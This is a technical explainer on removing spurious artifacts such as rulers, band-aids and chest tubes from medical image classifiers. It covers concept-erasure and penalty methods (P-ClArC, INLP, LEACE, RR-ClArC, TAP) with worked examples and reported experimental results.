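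Removing the pattern direction is guaranteed to make the groups' averages equal only for the images and features used to compute it. If the developer estimates the direction within one diagnostic class, as Dreyer and colleagues did, the averages become equal in that class but may still differ across the whole dataset. The averages may also differ if the developer estimates the direction from each feature's highest value in an image (max pooling) but applies the edit at every position on the layer's grid. Editing every position and then taking the highest values does not give the same result as editing the highest values directly. With average pooling, the order makes no difference.

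Guardedness also does not show that the edit has removed the artifact's true effect. If h also reflects differences in diagnosis, the edit makes the group averages equal partly by removing information about the disease, and it may still leave some of the change that a ruler itself causes.

### Removing one classifier after another

Before Belrose and colleagues published their result, a common way to remove a concept was to repeat the projection with new filter directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced this method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. The developer trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and projects the activations onto the nullspace of its weights, which is the set of all vectors at right angles to them. That classifier then gives the same output for every image. The developer trains a new classifier on the projected activations,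 projects off its weights too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than chance. The final edit multiplies the projections together:

P = Pₖ … P₂P₁.

INLP has to repeat the projection because each one disables only one classifier. In the two-neuron example, the first projection leaves half of the band-aid's effect in each neuron, so training a second classifier gives the direction (1, 1). Projecting off that direction too leaves (0, 0), which removes the band-aid completely, along with everything else. If d were the darkness of the lesion, no head could use it any more.

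Real networks have hundreds of features, so INLP does not usually delete them all, but it can delete many more dimensions than necessary. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a layer of the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method deleted 17 dimensions.

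Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. The single projection guarded gender about equally well and changed less of everything else, as fewer randomly chosen words acquired new nearest neighbours. INLP did better on one test of biased word associations, but the researchers doubt that it removed subtler forms of bias, because most of its effects appeared only after gender was already guarded. For an artifact with a yes-or-no label, there is little reason to prefer INLP to a single projection off the pattern direction.

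### The smallest edit that guards a concept

Guardedness requires P to delete the pattern direction but leaves the rest of P open. Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to change the activations as little as possible. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), minimises

E‖a′ − a‖²,

the average squared distance between the original and edited activations, over all edits of the form Pa + b that guard the concept. It has an exact formula, so the developer needs only averages and covariances, which one pass through the data can supply.

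LEACE first subtracts the overall average ā and whitens the activations. Whitening multiplies them by W = C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two features are correlated. In these new coordinates the pattern direction becomes Wh, and LEACE finds each image's component along it. Multiplying by W⁻¹ then converts this component back to the original units, which is the unwhitening step, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original activations. In one line,

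a′ = a − W⁻¹QW(a − ā),

where Q is the matrix that keeps only the component along Wh. If some features do not vary or are exact combinations of others, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.

For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

a′ = a − h [u · (a − ā)] / (u · h), with u = C⁻¹h.

The vector u is the filter direction of a regression without a penalty on its weights, so LEACE uses both estimators from the previous section. The filter direction, which is better at detecting the artifact, determines how much to subtract. The pattern direction, which better describes the artifact's effect, determines the line along which to subtract it. P-ClArC uses v for both purposes.

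In the two-neuron example, suppose half of the pictures contain a band-aid and d averages 0. Then ā = (½, 0), h = (1, 0) and u is parallel to (1, −1). A picture with a band-aid and d = 3 has activations (4, 3). Since u · (a − ā) = 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, LEACE moves it to (3.5, 3). A copy without the band-aid has activations (3, 3), which LEACE also moves to (3.5, 3). The band-aid no longer affects the activations, but both neurons still contain d. This works because subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's cancels d and leaves the band-aid's contribution.

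The table compares the methods on this example. Its last column is the output of a frozen head that adds the two neurons.

| Edit | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s + d | d | s + 2d |
| Projection off the filter direction | s/2 + d | s/2 + d | s + 2d |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection off the pattern direction | 0 | d | d |
| LEACE | d + ½ | d | 2d + ½ |

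LEACE moves every picture by half a unit, so the average squared change is ¼. A projection off the pattern direction must replace neuron 1 with a constant. Even with the best constant, ½, the average squared change is ¼ plus the variance of d. LEACE's advantage is therefore greater when neuron 1 varies more for other reasons.

P-ClArC is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point onto a flat surface at right angles to that surface. LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points along h onto a surface that may be tilted relative to h. An orthogonal projection gives the nearest point on a given surface, but Belrose and colleagues note that guardedness does not determine which surface to use. After whitening, all features vary equally and independently, so the filter and pattern directions coincide and the best surface is easy to find. The resulting edit is the smallest under any measure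 of squared distance, however it weights or combines the features, so the developer does not have to choose a measure.

LEACE does not use the disease label, so its edit can lose diagnostic information even when the average change is small. A subtle sign of disease may contribute little to the squared distance but strongly affect the prediction. A variant called SPLICE instead chooses the projection surface so that the features keep their covariance with the diagnosis.

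Oblique projections can also make activations larger, which orthogonal projections around the same average cannot do. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of some language models, the activations at certain layers grew until the calculation failed. They solved this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection. Both matrices delete h, so any blend of them also deletes h and keeps the concept guarded.

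### Frozen and refitted heads

Refitting the head can remove the difference in predictions between mean projection and LEACE. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if the developer then refits a linear head without a penalty on its weights. The proof assumes that the loss has a single best solution. In the table, mean projection leaves (0, d) and LEACE leaves (d + ½, d), but a new linear head can extract d from either.

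The two edits usually give different predictions when the head is frozen, as it normally is in P-ClArC. In the table, the output that depended on 2d depends on d after mean projection and still depends on 2d after LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues compared two methods of removing part-of-speech information before every layer of frozen language models. Without removal, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits per byte to predict text, where lower is better. This rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method equivalent to mean projection when the concept has only two values. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect. Some of the increase is expected because a model needs part-of-speech information to predict text. But both methods remove the same concept, so the gap between them suggests that SAL damaged other information. SAL also omits the constant that keeps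 the average activations in place, which may account for part of the gap.

Refitting can bring back some of the behaviour the edit was meant to correct. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Guardedness allows this because it makes averages equal over the whole dataset, not within each profession.

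### From the fitted data to new images

A developer has to estimate h, ā and C from a limited number of images, and the guarantee is exact on those images. He and colleagues confirmed this by applying LEACE to the activations of several image models, then training a linear classifier to detect the removed concept in the same data. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, was exactly 0.5 every time. This held for chest tubes in X-rays and for attributes such as smiling in photographs of faces.

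The group averages in new images differ slightly from those in the images used for fitting, so a small difference between the groups remains. On new photographs of faces, linear classifiers reached average AUROCs of between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model. Nonlinear classifiers recovered far more. He and colleagues show that, for a strong concept, the squared size of the remaining linear difference, measured in whitened units, grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of images. A rare artifact in a small hospital collection is therefore likely to leave a larger difference than a common one in a large archive, even though both have an AUROC of 0.5 when checked on the fitted data.

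## How do penalties on gradients and activations train a model to ignore an artifact?

P-ClArC edits the activations and leaves the head as it was. Another approach is to train the model for a few more passes through the data with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty.

The classification loss falls as the diagnoses become more accurate. The penalty rises with the model's use of the artifact, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some methods measure that use in pixel space, and others in activation space.

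### Penalties on pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Someone first draws a mask M for an image, with the value 1 at each pixel of the artifact and 0 elsewhere. The penalty for that image is

Σ_d [M_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k(x)]²,

where x_d is the value of pixel d and p_k(x) is the predicted probability of class k. Pixels outside the mask contribute nothing. Training can therefore lower the penalty only by making the output less sensitive to the ruler, which leaves the lesion as the basis for the diagnosis. Ross and colleagues decided against the opposite approach of requiring a large gradient on the lesion. Nobody knows how large it should be, and it can properly be close to zero in an image far from the boundary between two classes.

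One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network classified 99.6% of the training images and 55% of the test images correctly. With the penalty, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

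Only some images need masks. In a toy task with two equally good rules, a network needed about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset, to switch from one rule to the other. When every training batch included masked images, 50 masks were enough.

Choosing the penalty weight λ is harder because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out images, and if those images contain the same artifact, a model that uses the shortcut will score well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty term is about as large as the classification loss. In their tests, a much higher λ made the network guess at random.

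The input-gradient penalty also takes a lot of computation, because training computes gradients of the loss, and a loss that already contains a gradient requires second derivatives. Rieger and colleagues avoid these with contextual decomposition, which splits the model's output, layer by layer, into a part β that comes from the masked pixels and a part γ that contains everything else. Their penalty is the size of β, which the model can compute in the same forward pass as its prediction. On lesion photographs without patches, their penalty raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61, whereas the input-gradient penalty lowered it to 0.46. The comparison may be unfair to the input-gradient penalty, because its memory use prevented the researchers from trying many settings.

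Both methods need masks. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues generate masks automatically by tracing the concept score back to the pixels and keeping the most relevant ones. These masks show what the model responds to, which may be only part of the artifact. For the black circle of a microscope, the mask covered little more than the circle's border.

When an artifact covers the whole image, the mask is 1 everywhere, so the penalty reduces the model's sensitivity to every pixel, including those that show bone or lesion. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels can change in 50,176 independent directions. Brightening moves it along only one of them, and a mask cannot single out that direction. When Dreyer and colleagues applied the penalty to VGG-16 with a full-image mask, accuracy on the brightened hand X-rays stayed at 49.8%. Pahde and colleagues left the method out of their brightness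 experiment because they considered the artifact impossible to localise. An artifact spread across the image needs a correction along a single direction, which a concept direction provides in activation space.

### Adding the artifact to the activations

Anders and colleagues proposed Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), in which the developer adds the artifact to images of all classes during further training, so that it predicts the diagnosis poorly. Its counterpart, P-ClArC, removes the artifact from every image. In their two-class example, an artifact in one class had tilted the line between the classes. When they shifted some members of the other class by the same amount and continued training, the line returned almost to its original position.

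In a network, the developer inserts a calculation after the chosen layer:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − m₁).

The formula is the same as P-ClArC's, except that m₁ is the average activation of images *with* the artifact. A photograph without a ruler therefore receives the typical ruler score. The calculation is applied to a randomly chosen share p of the training images, which keep their diagnostic labels. Training changes only the layers after this calculation.

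Suppose a ruler appears in 20% of melanoma images and in no others. With p = 0.5, half of all images receive the ruler score, so 60% of melanoma images and 50% of the others now have that score. It is no longer a certain sign of melanoma, but it is still 1.2 times as common in melanoma images as in the others, which leaves some incentive to use it.

Setting p to 1 would remove that incentive, but every training image would then have the same score along v. A linear head's weight along v would only add a constant to every output, so the classification loss would not push that weight towards zero. The head would be fitted to images with the artifact, and without the inserted calculation, its outputs for clean images would be off by w · v times the difference in score. Leaving some images unchanged lets the head learn from both kinds.

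### Penalising the head's sensitivity

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, acts on the head's use of the direction more directly. Its penalty is

L(x) = (∇g(a(x)) · h)²,

which is the square of the slope S(x) behind the TCAV score. A penalty of zero therefore means that a trace of the artifact has no effect on the output. The square ensures that the penalty counts an artifact that lowers the output as much as one that raises it.

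On VGG-16 and the brightened hand X-rays, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of the slope by 92% compared with ordinary further training, and A-ClArC reduced it by 44%. For the message hidden in lesion photographs, RR-ClArC reduced it by 97% and A-ClArC by 42%. RR-ClArC was bound to do well on this measure because it minimises almost the same quantity. A-ClArC's result is more informative, and it left more than half of the sensitivity in place.

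RR-ClArC requires the developer to freeze every layer up to the one where h was estimated. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without reducing the model's reliance on the artifact. Suppose the first of two neurons carries the artifact, so h = (1, 0), and the head outputs 2a₁. The output's slope along h is 2, and the penalty is its square, 4. If the earlier layers could change, training might swap the roles of the two neurons and change the head's weights from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The output for every image would stay the same, but the penalty would fall to 0. Freezing the earlier layers prevents this by keeping the artifact in the direction h. However, the frozen layers also cannot learn new features, so the head can only recombine existing ones.

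The best λ varies widely. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to 10¹², and on the hand X-rays the best was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0. Raising λ improved accuracy on images with the artifact up to a point, then lowered it. They expect strong penalties to do more harm when h is inaccurate or overlaps with useful directions.

RR-ClArC adds less training time than the input-gradient penalty because it computes the gradient only back to the chosen layer, not all the way to the pixels. For VGG-16, training took about 20% longer on average with RR-ClArC and about 73% longer with the input-gradient penalty. Most of the 20% comes from one dataset of celebrity portraits, on which training with RR-ClArC took 67% longer. The table gives the extra training time on the two medical datasets.

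| Network | Lesions: input gradient | Lesions: RR-ClArC | Hand X-rays: input gradient | Hand X-rays: RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 3.1% | 61.6% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 8.8% | 0.9% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,215.6% | 2.5% | 1,034.7% | 1.2% |

### Correcting a single class

In a model with several classes, each output has its own slope S_k along h. Dreyer and colleagues combine the slopes in one penalty,

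L(x) = (Σ_k z_k S_k(x))²,

where the developer chooses the numbers z_k. Setting them all to 1 has a drawback, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. In the earlier band-aid example, the slopes are 0.5 for benign and −0.3 for melanoma, so the sum is 0.2 and the penalty only 0.04. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each z_k to +1 or −1 at random for each image. The sum is then 0.2 or 0.8 in size, equally often, and the penalty averages 0.34. This equals 0.5² + 0.3², so neither slope can hide the other.

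To correct one class, the developer sets its z_k to 1 and the rest to 0. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a timestamp on half of the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen the shortcut, they also stamped 0.1% of images from all classes and relabelled them as tench during training. The model should ignore the timestamp when identifying tench, but it can legitimately use similar digits to identify a digital clock.

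The researchers then added the timestamp to images of every class and picked out the 20 classes whose outputs rose most. For VGG-16, these included digital clocks, scoreboards and cash machines. P-ClArC and A-ClArC both reduced the network's accuracy on clean images of these related classes. The input-gradient penalty did not, and neither did RR-ClArC when it targeted only the tench output. RR-ClArC did reduce accuracy on them when it targeted all classes. ResNet-18 differed in that P-ClArC raised its accuracy on the related classes. This can happen because P-ClArC adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less of it than average.

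A chest X-ray model that reports both enlarged hearts and implanted devices would need this kind of selectivity, since a pacemaker should not influence the first output but must influence the second. Selectivity is less suitable when the model chooses between classes to give a single diagnosis. In the band-aid example, correcting only the benign output would remove its slope of 0.5, but the band-aid would still lower the melanoma output. Each unit of band-aid would then shift the comparison towards benign by 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the developer would have to correct both outputs.

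### Penalising the activations themselves

RR-ClArC leaves the artifact in the activations and trains the head to disregard it. A penalty can instead train the earlier layers to stop responding to the artifact. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, do this with masks. A convolutional layer preserves the layout of the image, so a mask shrunk to the size of the layer's grid shows roughly where the artifact's activations are. Their Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP) adds up all activations in that region, at several layers:

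penalty = (1/L) Σ_l Σ_ij M_ij^l A_ij^l,

where L is the number of layers, M^l is the mask for layer l, and A_ij^l is the sum of all features at position (i, j). They first widen the mask by one pixel on each side, because an activation also depends on neighbouring pixels.

The networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has pushed a neuron's input below zero, its activation is zero and a slight change in the pixels does not alter it. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising activations with the targeted activation penalty (TAP) is enough to bring the input gradient at the artifact's pixels to zero as well. TAP needs no second derivatives. VGG-16 processed 11.8 batches per second with TAP, 12.1 with no penalty and 2.6 with the input-gradient penalty, which also used more than twice as much memory.

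Zhang and colleagues tested TAP on 5,232 chest X-rays of children. They wrote "ABC" on normal images and "XYZ" on images with pneumonia, then swapped the letters in the test set. The swap hardly affected three networks trained with TAP, but a DenseNet-121 trained with the input-gradient penalty still relied on the letters. In example images from a ResNet-18, the letters reappeared in the deeper layers' activations despite the input-gradient penalty.

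They also replaced hand-drawn masks with automatic ones. They trained a second network on a clean 1% of the data and masked the pixels to which its output was least sensitive. This worked well for pneumonia but was unreliable for grading arthritis in knee X-rays, where some networks still used the letters.

A similar penalty on the concept score, such as (h · (a − m))², would require training the earlier layers, which RR-ClArC freezes, because freezing them fixes each image's score and the penalty then cannot affect training. However, trainable layers can move the artifact to another direction, as in the example of the swapped neurons. They can also halve the score while the head doubles its weights, which lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. By penalising every feature at the artifact's position, TAP makes it harder for the layers to move the artifact to another direction,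 but this is possible only if the artifact has a specific position.

### The link with projection

For a linear head with output w · a + b, the gradient is w for every image, and the RR-ClArC penalty is (w · h)². As λ grows without limit, the trained head approaches the best head with w · h = 0.

Refitting the head on projected activations leads to the same choice. For a linear head, projecting the activations off h has the same effect as removing the component of the weights along h, so the refitted head acts on the original activations with weights at right angles to h. Conversely, a head whose weights are at right angles to h gives the same output before and after the projection. Both procedures therefore minimise the same loss over the same set of heads. The clean average in the P-ClArC formula makes no difference, because it only adds a constant that b can absorb.

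P-ClArC with a frozen head is not equivalent. Suppose that y is 1 if the patient has the disease and s is 1 if the image contains the artifact, and that the activations are

a₁ = y + s and a₂ = y/2.

The head outputs a₁, and the artifact's direction is (1, 0). P-ClArC replaces a₁ with a constant, so the frozen head no longer responds to the disease. With a strong penalty, training moves the weight from the first neuron to the second, and the weights (0, 2) give exactly y. So further training can recover disease information that P-ClArC alone would lose, if other features carry it.

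With a finite λ, some reliance on the artifact remains. Let r = w · h, and let r₀ be its value before the correction. If the classification loss rises by ½c(r − r₀)² as r moves away from r₀, then the total loss is lowest at

r = r₀ · c / (c + 2λ).

With r₀ = 0.6 and c = 1, r is 0.12 at λ = 2 and about 0.006 at λ = 50. The more the shortcut helps on the training data, the larger c is and the stronger the penalty has to be. Doubling the length of h also multiplies the penalty by four. The best λ for one network is therefore a poor guide to the best λ for another.

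### Tiny steps and large artifacts

A linear head has the same slope everywhere, so if its slope along h is zero, moving any distance along h has no effect on its output. In a deeper head, the slope can differ from image to image. The penalty then limits only the effect of tiny steps from the training images' activations, and a real artifact may shift activations by a large step.

Suppose that h has length 1 and the head's output is ReLU(h · a − 3). A clean image with h · a = 1 gives an output of 0. A tiny step along h still leaves h · a below 3, so the slope and the penalty are also 0. The penalty on the clean image is 0 even though an artifact that adds 5h to a would raise h · a to 6 and the output to 3.

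The penalty does respond to images that already contain the artifact, because the slope at h · a = 6 is 1. If these are only 1% of the training images, however, the average penalty is just 0.01. It can also be zero for both kinds of image. The output

ReLU(h · a − 3) − ReLU(h · a − 4)

rises from 0 to 1 as h · a goes from 3 to 4 and is flat everywhere else. Its slope is zero at 1 and at 6, yet the artifact still raises the output by 1. P-ClArC would prevent this by setting h · a to 1 for every image. A-ClArC could also expose it, since it moves images the full distance to the typical artifact score, and the classification loss rises if the change in output makes the diagnosis worse.

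Penalties on pixels have the same weakness. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal coordinate should matter. With an input-gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical at the training points but curved elsewhere, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. The boundary became straight only when they added a strong penalty on all the network's weights, which makes its output smoother but can reduce accuracy. They also proved that a Gaussian process, a type of regression model, can have a gradient of zero at every training point and still change its output in proportion to the size of a disturbance to the input, unless the fitted function is very smooth.

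An alternative to penalizing gradients is to change the masked pixels during training and require the right answer for the altered images too. This tests larger changes directly, but it becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant pixels grows. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the correct answer, and one relevant feature with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the irrelevant features, their combined weight is D/(D + K), which approaches 1 as D increases. Combining altered images with a gradient penalty worked best in their experiments, reducing the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method. The difficulty is smaller in activation space because A-ClArC only has to vary activations along one direction, but the method depends on that direction being correct.

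## Why does removing the direction also remove information about disease?

Every correction described so far suppresses one direction in the activations, together with anything else that varies along it. Information about disease can lie along an artifact's direction for three reasons:

- The images that the developer uses to estimate the direction may differ in disease as well as in the artifact. The estimate then points partly towards the disease.
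- The network may use the same features for the artifact and for signs of disease. Even a perfect estimate of the artifact's direction then overlaps with the disease.
- The concept may itself be evidence of disease, as a pacemaker is of heart disease.

### Images that mix artifact and disease

The pattern direction is the difference between the average activations of images with and without the artifact. Let p₁ be the share of patients with the disease among images that contain the artifact, and p₀ the share among images that do not. Suppose that the artifact shifts the activations by the same average amount in healthy and diseased patients, and let c be the average for healthy patients without the artifact. The two group averages are then

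m₀ = c + p₀ × (disease effect),

m₁ = c + (artifact effect) + p₁ × (disease effect).

Subtracting one from the other gives

h = (artifact effect) + (p₁ − p₀) × (disease effect).

The pattern direction therefore matches the artifact's true effect only if both groups have the same disease rate, or if the disease shifts the activations along the same line as the artifact. If the artifact affects healthy and diseased patients differently, the formula still holds, provided we average the artifact's effect over the images that contain it and measure the disease's effect in images without the artifact.

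Collecting more images does not reduce this error, because the disease term depends on how the artifact and the disease occur together. For chest tubes and collapsed lungs in the New Zealand X-rays, p₁ − p₀ is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77, so the pattern direction for the tube includes about three quarters of the full disease effect. He and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for covariances, with one part from the concept's association with the activations among patients with the same diagnosis and another from the association between the concept and the diagnosis.

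### A worked example

Suppose that a ruler raises neuron 1 by 2 and the disease raises neuron 2 by 2, so the artifact effect is (2, 0) and the disease effect is (0, 2). Each neuron also has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. If 75% of patients photographed with a ruler have the disease and 25% of the others do, p₁ − p₀ is 0.5 and

h = (2, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (2, 1).

This is 27 degrees away from the ruler's true direction. Deleting it leaves only the combination of neurons at right angles to it,

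u = (2a₂ − a₁)/√5,

which also has noise of variance 1. The disease raises u by 4/√5 = 1.79, whereas it raised neuron 2 by 2. When two groups have normally distributed scores with variance 1 and averages Δ apart, the AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On images without a ruler, the best attainable AUROC therefore falls from 0.921 to 0.897.

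The damage is greater on images with a ruler. The projection changes the ruler's effect from (2, 0) to

(2, 0) − (4/5)(2, 1) = (0.4, −0.8),

and the disease's effect from (0, 2) to (−0.8, 1.6). Consider a frozen head that outputs the activation of neuron 2 and raises an alarm when it exceeds 1. Before the correction, this head ignored the ruler completely. Afterwards, a ruler lowers its output by half as much as the disease raises it, so patients with a ruler appear healthier than they are. The table shows the result with P-ClArC, which keeps the average clean image in place.

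| Patient | Average output before | Average output after | Alarms before | Alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no ruler | 0 | 0.1 | 16% | 16% |
| Diseased, no ruler | 2 | 1.7 | 84% | 78% |
| Healthy, ruler | 0 | −0.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Diseased, ruler | 2 | 0.9 | 84% | 46% |

The head now misses more than half of the diseased patients who were photographed with a ruler. The projection would overcorrect a head that had relied on the ruler. With weights (0.5, 1), for example, a ruler raises the output by 1 before the projection and lowers it by 0.6 afterwards.

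Before the correction, the average output of neuron 2 was 1.5 for images with a ruler and 0.5 for the rest, entirely because illness was more common among patients with a ruler. The disease rates still differ after the projection, so it can make both averages 0.5 only by lowering the scores of patients with a ruler.

He and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the edited activations guard a concept associated with the disease. No linear score can then both distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones and give the same average to patients with the same diagnosis regardless of the concept. If the disease raises a score by d in both groups, the concept must shift it by −(p₁ − p₀)d, which is −0.5 × 1.6 = −0.8 in the example.

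The shift most affects comparisons between a diseased patient whose image contains a ruler and a healthy patient whose image does not. The chance that the diseased patient scores higher falls from 0.921 to 0.736. When only the healthy patient's image has a ruler, that chance rises to 0.971, but such pairs are one-ninth as common if half of all images contain a ruler. With that share of rulers, the AUROC over all images falls to 0.81. Refitting a linear head cannot prevent this, because u is the only combination of the two neurons that remains.

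Removing the direction loses more information about disease when the artifact is faint. If the ruler raised neuron 1 by only 0.5, the pattern direction would be (0.5, 1), which points mostly towards the disease. Deleting it would reduce the disease separation from 2 to 0.89 and the best AUROC on images without a ruler to 0.736. Developers who try to remove a faint artifact using an unbalanced collection may therefore remove mainly information about the disease.

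### Mixed directions in trained networks

Bareeva and colleagues first estimated pattern directions for three artifacts in ISIC2019 by comparing ordinary photographs with and without each artifact. They also made estimates from pairs, pasting the artifact into clean photographs and comparing each altered photograph with its original, so both groups had the same patients. The table shows how closely each estimate aligns, on average, with the change in activations that pasting caused. The first number in each cell is for pairs and the second is for ordinary photographs.

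| Network | Light reflection | Band-aid | Skin marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.44 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.66 / 0.33 | 0.45 / −0.08 | 0.44 / −0.01 |

For band-aids and skin markers in EfficientNet-B0, the direction from ordinary photographs was almost at right angles to the artifact's measured effect, so projecting it out would remove something other than the artifact. Differences in diagnosis probably contribute to this direction, since all three artifacts are associated with particular diagnoses in this dataset, but the photographs may differ in other ways too. The comparison also favours the direction from pairs, because the researchers measured the artifact's effect by pasting it in the same way as in the pairs.

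In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) created such a mixture deliberately. They trained a VGG16 network to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits and added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Heatmaps of the concept score showed that the pattern direction for the timestamp then responded to the box as well. Projecting out this direction reduced accuracy on clean portraits. The box alone cannot explain that loss, since the clean portraits contained no boxes. The timestamp was associated much more strongly with blond hair than with the box, which may have mixed hair colour into the direction too.

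The same researchers found this overlap between natural concepts. Beards and neckties often appear together in the portraits because both are common in pictures of men, and their estimated directions were similar. Concepts that rarely appear together, such as moustaches and make-up, had opposing directions. In medical images, the same problem could affect any two findings that tend to occur in the same patients.

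### Equal disease rates

A developer can remove the disease term by estimating the direction from groups with equal disease rates. The simplest way is to use patients with a single diagnosis, as Dreyer and colleagues did. Another is to weight the images so that the rates are equal. In the worked example, either method gives the correct direction, (2, 0). Projecting it out removes the ruler's whole effect and leaves the disease separation at 2.

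The edited activations then still contain information about the ruler, because neuron 2 remains higher on average among patients with a ruler. That difference is information about the disease, so the edit should preserve it.

Equal rates may be hard to achieve. The New Zealand collection contains 1,423 X-rays with a chest tube, but only 170 of these show no collapsed lung. A direction estimated from patients without the disease would depend on those 170 images. If every image with an artifact had one diagnosis and every image without it had another, the data could not separate the effect of the artifact from that of the disease.

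Diagnostic labels also leave out differences in severity. If doctors insert tubes mainly when a large part of the lung has collapsed, patients with a tube will have more severe disease than other patients with the same label. The estimated direction then includes a severity effect even when the labelled disease is equally common in patients with and without tubes. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar problem when developers force a network to represent two groups of patients identically within each diagnosis. If one group is more severely ill, the same activations will represent different degrees of illness in the two groups.

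Balancing also does nothing about features that the artifact and disease share inside the network, or about concepts that are themselves clinical evidence.

### Classifiers that use disease features

Filter directions, which come from the weights of a classifier, can include disease features even when the disease rates are equal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this under conditions that ought to favour the classifier. They assume that

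- separate neurons represent the concept and the main task, so the network itself does not mix them;
- the concept's own neurons are enough to detect it with 100% accuracy;
- among the examples closest to the boundary of a classifier that uses only those neurons, the task neurons also separate examples with the concept from those without it.

A classifier trained to find the widest margin, such as an SVM, will then give the task neurons some weight. This moves the boundary further from the closest examples but doesn't improve accuracy.

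Four images are enough to show how. Let the first neuron represent the artifact and the second the disease:

| Image | Activations | After projection off (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact, diseased | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Artifact, healthy | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No artifact, healthy | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No artifact, diseased | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first neuron perfectly separates images with the artifact from those without it, and the two closest images are a distance of 1 from that boundary. In those two images, the second neuron has the same sign as the first. A classifier with weights (1, 1) has a boundary 1.41 from all four images. An SVM therefore learns these weights, which point 45 degrees away from the artifact's direction.

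Suppose a frozen head uses only the second neuron and so diagnoses all four images correctly. After the projection, a diseased patient with the artifact and a healthy patient without it have identical activations, so no head can distinguish them. The second neuron's new value is (a₂ − a₁)/2, so it now depends on the artifact. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing and show that later projections cannot undo it.

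In this example, half of the patients in each group are diseased, so the group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the pattern direction is exactly right. Balancing the disease rates protects the pattern direction because that direction depends on averages. It doesn't necessarily protect the SVM's weights, which depend on the examples nearest the boundary.

INLP can do much more damage. In the earlier band-aid example, two rounds deleted everything. Kumar and colleagues show that enough rounds can delete everything with any number of neurons, as long as each new classifier uses something the earlier projections left in place.

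Researchers tested this on text classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the concept, so that the classifiers would not use it. Removing the concept should then have no effect, so any loss of accuracy must come from damage to other information. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction, but not when the two were uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept and the task were correlated.

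Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem in an artificial task where a classifier had to detect number words and the concept to be removed was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of examples. When the researchers stopped INLP as soon as accuracy started to fall, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25%, more than it had before they applied INLP.

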